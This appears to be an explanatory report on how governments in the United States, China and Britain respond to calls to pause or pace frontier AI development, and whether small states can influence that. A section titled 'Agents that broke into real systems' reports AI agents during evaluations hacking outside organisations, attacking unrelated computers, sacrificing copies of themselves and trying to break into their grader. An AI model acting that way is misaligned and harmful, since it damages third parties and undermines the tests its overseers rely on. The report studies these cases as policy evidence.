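# How national governments respond to calls to pause frontier AI development, and whether small states can influence it

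## What calls for a pause ask of governments

Calls to pause frontier AI are public appeals to halt or slow work on the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known early one is a March 2023 open letter from researchers and campaigners. By the end of 2026, the head of a leading developer was asking for a law letting officials block a training run, while still rejecting a pause itself. The appeals involve very different government actions, so a minister who rejects one has not necessarily rejected the others.

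"Frontier AI" means the most capable models at any given time, so each generation drops out of the category as the next arrives. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), Alberto narrows the group further, arguing that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that the rest will struggle to catch up. To make such a model, a company first trains it by running enormous amounts of data through data centres full of specialised chips. The field calls this computing power "compute". The company then tests the model, uses it internally and sells access to it. A pause could apply to any of these stages, and a rule that covered only sales would still allow training.

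*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists risks that could lead people to want a government to stop frontier AI development: loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so this list comes from inside the industry. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, seems to have influenced developers most in 2026. According to Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic does not claim to have reached full recursive self-improvement,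 since people still pick the problems and judge the results. The fear is that if AI systems take over that work too, the people who are supposed to check each new model will be unable to keep up with the systems producing it.

Leading AI companies that have these worries could pause on their own, but none has, and they cite competition with each other as the reason. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have publicly acknowledged that no single lab can risk slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Anthropic accepts that one lab could pause tomorrow, but expects that this would mostly change which lab is ahead. In June 2026, OpenAI's position was that democratic governments should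 set the rules and the pace, rather than companies acting on their own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. Calls for a pause are therefore directed at governments, which can bind every company at once, remove the antitrust problem and negotiate with other governments.

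### A six-month pause, then an open-ended ban

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised both of the large public appeals. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium, a pause with the force of law, if the labs did not agree quickly. It also asked policymakers for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, auditing, and liability for harm, but these requests got much less attention.

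More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, according to Fortune (2023). They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By September, when the six months ended without a pause, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

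Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter is that nobody could say what the labs would do with the extra time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, and he compared studying their alignment (whether an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The objection is reasonable as applied to alignment research but weaker against the rest of the letter, because setting up a regulator takes years regardless of what the models can do in the meantime.

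The Future of Life Institute's next attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was shorter and stricter. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared with the launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories are unusually varied and include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted five Nobel laureates and over 50,000 signatures soon afterwards. By late July 2026 there were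 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

A state that granted this request would ban superintelligence but leave today's models alone, whereas the 2023 signers would not have exempted anything above GPT-4. The ban has no fixed end date. It would last until scientists agree and the public buys in, which could be never. Its signers did not say who should impose it, but in practice it is a demand on states, because they have the power to prohibit. The signers also left open who would declare that scientists agree, and whether public buy-in means a referendum, a poll or a vote in parliament. Since a developer cannot be sure in advance what a training run will produce, a law would also need some measurable stand-in for superintelligence, such as an amount of compute. Some legislators have taken up the drafting, among them Representative Greg Casar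 and Senator Bernie Sanders in the United States.

### The developers' own versions

Anthropic published its proposal on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but they did not ask anyone to pause that summer. For a pause to mean much, they argue, several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes.

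Favaro and Clark acknowledge that verifying a pause would be hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many innocent uses, and anyone who secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build verification for a complex technology, but note that such regimes took decades. If a working system existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause provided that other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which is weaker than a promise. A front-runner also gives up relatively little by offering this, since a simultaneous stop would freeze the ranking with Anthropic near the top. So far, the company has asked governments for almost nothing beyond taking part in conversations.

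Within a week, Amodei had asked for more. He wanted the state to have the authority to block dangerous AI systems, with tougher regulation to follow if the threat grew (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, without necessarily halting it. The signers addressed only the US government, asking it to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200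 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The statement does not call for a halt or set a date or threshold.

On launch day, 1,134 people signed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list that evening and counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Both totals are far below 71,390, but a slowdown would restrain the signers' own work, and they included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had raised the need for pacing with White House officials. The signers' request is also the easiest of all for a government to grant,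 because Washington could fund verification research for years without slowing anyone down.

### Agents that broke into real systems

Two weeks before that letter, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks autonomously) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation on 26 August and found that about 700 agents joined the attack. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises it, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and Amodei describes the industry's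 other cases as similar but less severe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and, by his own estimate, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-ins are documented, and governments now cite them.

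### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. His two main reasons were the attack and the speed-up that comes from using AI to build AI. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

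Amodei's plan has three steps, each requiring government action. First, Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and governments should require its competitors to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the US government would have to waive antitrust law to allow this. Third, the democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, especially China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement for those talks, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the lowest to a full pause at the highest. Between them is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei likens to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet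 missiles.

Infobae complains that Anthropic committed to only one thing on its own, letting others monitor it, and that any actual slowdown always depended on someone else. This was accurate in September. The New Indian Express disputes the comparison with missiles because satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators are presumably Amodei's answer, since they would work inside the building and he calls them the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. But they can do this only in countries that let them in. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips away from China while asking China to slow down, and it is not obvious why Beijing would accept that combination.

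On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted, which made a federal law a livelier prospect than it had been. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in some detail:

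1. Companies at or near the frontier must assess risks when they start training a new model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release, and must publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or auditors with government approval, test the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, its internal use or its training under a clear procedure.
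3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company with a markedly more capable model waits roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with capability, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short of the standard for its level.

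Federal law would set minimum standards, and American states could set stricter ones in most areas. A company that complied with federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The waiting period, the most novel item, would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to shape its successor. Anthropic is asking for at least 60 days. Its own trial, already under way, keeps a frontier-advancing model out of capability research, but not safety research, for 14 days after training. The company has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. This delay is a modest example of a company slowing down alone, so Infobae's September complaint needs amending.

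Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that the first reason counts against an American pause that China ignores, but not against one that includes China. Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined. This matters to governments deciding whether to spend effort on a treaty, because their work on verification could win his support only if he would want such a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts consider Amodei's whole outline too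 weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

### The answers open to a government

A government that receives these requests has five broad answers, here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. It can refuse to slow anything, typically on the ground that a rival would take the lead.
2. It can accept voluntary commitments. Companies promise tests, audits or outside evaluators, and the law does nothing to them if they break the promise.
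3. It can make monitoring and reporting mandatory, so that developers must assess risks, open themselves to checks and tell officials about serious failures.
4. It can take a stop power, the legal authority to order a company to withdraw a model or halt its training.
5. It can impose a halt, by national law or by agreement with other states.

Mandatory reporting and the power to stop a model are listed separately, but each depends on the other. Officials need the power to stop a model if they are to act on the reports they receive. Without reports, they would have to decide when to use that power based on rumour or whatever a competitor chooses to tell them.

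The United States has already seen a version of the latter. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. The administration acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A week later the models were still off, and thezvi argued that the fix the administration demanded was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code can also reveal where the weakness was. So a government may be able to stop a model without having passed an AI law. The order applied to models already in use, not to the training of new ones. It also lacked the clear procedure that Amodei wants in legislation, which would have to settle disputes such as what counts as a fix.

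The signers of the 2023 and 2025 calls wanted a halt. Amodei's November outline combines mandatory reporting, a power to order a stop, and a short automatic delay on one particular use of new models. A government could grant everything in "Pacing the Frontier" and still refuse to slow any company, so support for building the tools of a pause is poor evidence that a government would use them.

### Small states and middle powers

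Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate. They include small states, which have roughly ten million people or fewer, the usual limit for the Forum of Small States at the United Nations, and middle powers, which are larger but still lack the frontier AI industry of the United States or China. Finland and Norway, with about 5.6 million people each, and Singapore, with about 6 million, are small states. The Netherlands, with about 18 million, Australia, with about 28 million, and Canada, with about 41 million, are middle powers. The small-state limit is based only on population, so it includes rich countries such as Norway and Singapore, either of which could afford a capable AI regulator more easily than many countries ten times their size.

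In principle, a small state can give any of the five answers, but the effect of each would differ from that in a larger state. If Finland ordered a halt to frontier training, no leading developer would have to stop anything, because none trains its models there. Finland could use a stop power to keep a model off its own market. A Finnish reporting duty could apply to companies that want to sell in Finland, but only for as long as they consider 5.6 million customers worth the work of reporting.

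## The United States and China: competition, voluntary controls and bilateral talks

Most of the companies that would have to pause are American, so the US government's response matters most. China's matters second most, because Chinese developers are the rivals American officials have in mind when they refuse to pause. President Donald Trump has ruled out slowing American AI development. His administration has nevertheless shut down two models, signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI accidents.

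### The American case against slowing down

Trump made the competitive argument on 26 September 2026, after the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had spent three days in Washington. He told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and estimated the American lead over China at a year or more. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes a shorter version of the argument from November, "whoever wins SI wins". If the military and economic rewards go mostly to whoever is ahead, even a brief delay could mean a permanent loss for the United States.

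"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use the term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. The new name confuses the debate about a pause because it also covers today's chatbots, while the 2025 statement against superintelligence concerned only future systems. An American bill to ban superintelligence would now have to specify which meaning applies.

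Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, told CNBC on 20 November that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American labs to stay ahead, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This is a good argument, because defenders need models at least as capable as the attackers' to find the holes in their software first. A pause that some developers ignored would leave hospitals and banks relying on older systems. But Bessent was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out break-ins over the summer.

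Trump's objections to regulation are also economic. According to Frudd, he told Fox News after the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the summit itself he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he said the technology, which he called "almost completely good", has "some bad elements". The White House was hostile to international rules before the September statements. At a summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

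Trump also posted shortly before Xi's visit that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). On this view, officials don't need to slow every model in advance because they can deal with a dangerous one when it appears.

On Trump's figure of a one-year American lead, Amodei's proposed waiting period, at its usual maximum of 90 days, would use up a quarter of that lead. Four such waits could use up all of it if China did not delay too. The competitive argument is therefore strong against an open-ended American pause but rather weak against a single short delay. It does not apply to a pause that China joins and both sides can verify, which is what most advocates now say they want.

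The administration already tries to slow frontier AI development in one country, China. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These officials evidently believe that restricting compute slows progress, as do advocates of a pause, who want restrictions to apply everywhere.

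### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

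The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a secret testing process. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies measure how good a model is at advanced cyber operations and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They also design a framework under which developers can volunteer such models for government review. The review could last up to 30 days, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for it in their release schedules. A company that takes part might therefore release a model a month late, but its training would continue as before.

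This is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability that triggers a stated action, and advocates of pacing have been asking for such thresholds. But it measures only one kind of ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and superb at designing its own successor would fall outside it. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models have crossed it or whether officials have changed it. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60 days ran out, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the voluntary framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

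Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. Skadden thinks the order could still become the basis for more substantial oversight. That seems right, since the tests and testers would already be in place if Congress wanted to make testing mandatory.

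### What the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension shows

That same month, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both of which it has since cleared. This showed that the government could force a company to withdraw models, even though it had just disclaimed any power to approve models in advance.

Although export controls govern what leaves the country, they can also shut down an American product at home. A model served over the internet has users abroad, and American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have no way to comply except by shutting the model down for all of them.

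A government opposed to a pause therefore already has the power, in practice, to stop the use of existing models, but it is much less clear that it can stop training. A training run in a Texas data centre exports nothing. Officials might try to apply the law to the foreign researchers on the project, since the leading labs employ many, but that would stretch a law written for another purpose, and the company would have good reason to challenge it in court.

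The episode partly supports the claim that existing authority is enough, at least for acting quickly. But the June order's threshold was not yet ready, so officials relied on Amazon's tip, and they had no agreed test of what would count as a fix. Without a published standard, officials with this kind of power can stop a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one, and the developer cannot know beforehand which will happen.

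Washington stopped one company while its American competitors carried on, so the suspension never put the country's lead over China at stake. That makes it a poor test of whether the government would accept a pause, which would require stopping all the companies at once. Trump refuses to do that, and nothing that happened to Anthropic in June suggests he would be more willing next time.

### The White House accord

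On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
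2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". It establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

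That is a little harsh. The first layer covers training as well as release, unlike the June order, and the clause about hacking responds directly to the summer's break-ins. All the large American developers signed, so none can complain that the others were left out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step".

But the reports go no further than the company's board. If an auditor found that a model kept escaping its test environment, the board committee would have to deal with it, but the four layers do not require anyone to tell a government agency or to stop training in the meantime. Amodei's November outline is stricter on both points. His company, Anthropic, signed the accord anyway, presumably because weak controls that bind every competitor equally, even if only morally, do not put it at a disadvantage.

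The administration has since added deadlines. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December (SpaceX attended for xAI), and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by then a process for checking that models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. These are the first commitments under the accord that an outsider could tell a company had broken, although a company could meet them all by hiring a lenient auditor.

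The text concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". With Democrats about to control Congress, that sentence may matter more than the four layers. Some Democrats want much more than codification. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted an essay in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubted that humans could stay in control of a vastly smarter system. She wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, and that it could not wait until 2027. VOA quotes her alongside Trump's remarks in Shenzhen. The gap between their positions suggests how hard it would be to get his signature on any bill.

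### China's official position

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for AI to remain under "human control". At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Xinhua news agency. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, contains the same demand.

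Taken literally, this would forbid an uncontrollable superintelligence, as the signers of the 2025 statement also want. But Xi named no test of control and did not say what a developer should do if its model failed one. The government is at least as keen on progress. In May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should "promote the development and governance of AI", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Chinese officials did not ask developers to stop training AI models in any of these statements.

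China does more than the United States to control which AI services reach its public. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. This is close to the preclearance that Trump disclaimed in his June order. However, the measures do not cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. They therefore exclude research and internal use, the stages at which a model might help to build its successor.

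China also wants new international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. Governments are unlikely to negotiate a halt in an organisation that exists partly to spread AI more widely. Seven months later the American delegation in India rejected global governance, so for now the two governments do not agree on whether there should be an international body for AI at all.

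Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. His signature shows that a prominent scientist in China can publicly back a ban, but it does not commit any official to one. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua, had more modest hopes for talks with Washington. He suggested to AFP in May that the two sides share experience in managing AI's effects, such as those on youth employment, and discuss exports of high-end chips in separate meetings.

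It is unclear whether China would accept a pause if the United States offered one. Xi Jinping's public statements do not settle the question, and American officials who say China would never agree are also guessing. China is behind, so a pause would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask for chips in return. But slowing the United States could also make it easier for China to catch up.

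### The US-China dialogue, in two versions

The two governments have announced their AI dialogue several times. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Guo said the leaders had "agreed to launch" one, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September the White House announced that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. On 11 November Bessent said they had launched it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

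ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026".

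The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said Xi had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the State Council kept writing "AI". The disagreement is harmless while the two sides are only talking. It would become an obstacle if they tried to draft a limit on superintelligence, because they would first have to agree on what the word covers.

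The incident channel is the more practical half of the deal. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. But by 17 November, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

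VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes American analysts on what the channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of trigger matters because July's break-in at Hugging Face might have met Triolo's test but not Chan's if the target had been Chinese.

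Triolo's first condition is awkward for Washington because developers have no general duty to report AI incidents, except under the laws of a few American states. Under the accord, reports go to company boards. The White House could therefore promise Beijing a prompt warning but learn of the incident only through the press. To make the channel reliable, it would need the kind of mandatory reporting it has so far avoided at home.

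A pause would need far more than a hotline, because each side would have to let the other inspect its data centres. Trump was discussing much milder cooperation when he said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much incentive to make concessions.

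### Shenzhen in November, Miami in December

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour before lunch. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the "next exchange" promised in the September texts. If it was, AI shared the agenda with trade, Taiwan, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and mentions no major breakthrough.

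Trump spoke more warmly on his return than he had in September. He announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has not said what these would contain. He had denounced "globalist regulation" the same week, and the two remarks are compatible only if he means rules that each country writes for itself.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on AI, though Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the new agreement. It would also restrict only how armies use AI, leaving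 developers free to build whatever they like. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

The meeting showed that Beijing will discuss AI safety while Washington restricts its chips, at least when the talks require no concessions. Washington announced new restrictions three days beforehand, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug and pledged to work together on AI. This bears on the common worry that American chip controls make any agreement with China impossible. It is much harder to say whether Beijing would also agree to slow AI development under those conditions, and no one has yet asked Xi in public.

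The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but he has also told reporters only that China would be represented in some form. The G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and could not agree on a joint text, so the United States issued its own statement, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The statement covered supply chains, energy, industrial overcapacity and civil nuclear technology.

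Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports that the leaders' agenda includes new technologies, energy security and the removal of administrative barriers. Britain will have to make the case for its own AI proposal for the summit to a host who wants fewer rules.

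## Britain: from refusing a moratorium to proposing an international compact

Peers, MPs and campaigners repeatedly raised the idea of a pause with the British government in 2026, and ministers had to answer on the record. Over the year the government became far more worried about AI, but it didn't agree to halt any AI development. Britain has more to regulate than most countries outside the United States and China, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns it. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, so ministers don't have to rely on what developers tell them.

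### A promise of binding rules

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the promise and complains that, more than a year later, ministers had not introduced a bill. Its writer, who had signed an open letter calling for an international ban on superintelligence, wanted a law that made pursuing it illegal, with AISI as the regulator.

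Ministers in this period talked mostly about growth. In February 2025, Kyle said, "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He did take some dangers seriously. In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI that December. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised AISI's report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of policy.

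### The Lords debate of January 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers about superintelligence on 26 January 2026. The minister replied that people still disagree about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can build it, and that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary records. Under this approach, the medicines regulator oversees AI in healthcare and the financial regulator oversees AI in banks, but no regulator oversees the general-purpose model these applications are built on. When another peer asked about the consultation on binding rules that the government had promised, the minister gave no date.

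Three days later Hunt opened a short debate in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber. He asked what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium and five opposed it or thought it would not work. The split did not follow party lines, since Hunt's fellow Labour peer Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

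Hunt argued that the companies are racing because each fears the others, so none will slow down first. He thought the great powers had their own reasons to agree, because a country that puts AI into its weapons could lose control of them. He also pointed out that states had signed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and claimed that every country signed it within two years. In fact, universal ratification took until 2009, but the protocol was in force within two years, which is fast for a treaty that restricts an industry.

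Hunt's most interesting precedent was Britain's 14-day limit on embryo experiments, an example he borrowed from Baroness Harding. A government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in the 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Hunt said that the settled rules became an advantage for British researchers. This is a good argument for legislating early, but the limit is less good as a model for a moratorium, because it was easy to measure and Britain could enforce it in its own laboratories. Nobody has a comparable measure for superintelligence, and most of the relevant laboratories are abroad.

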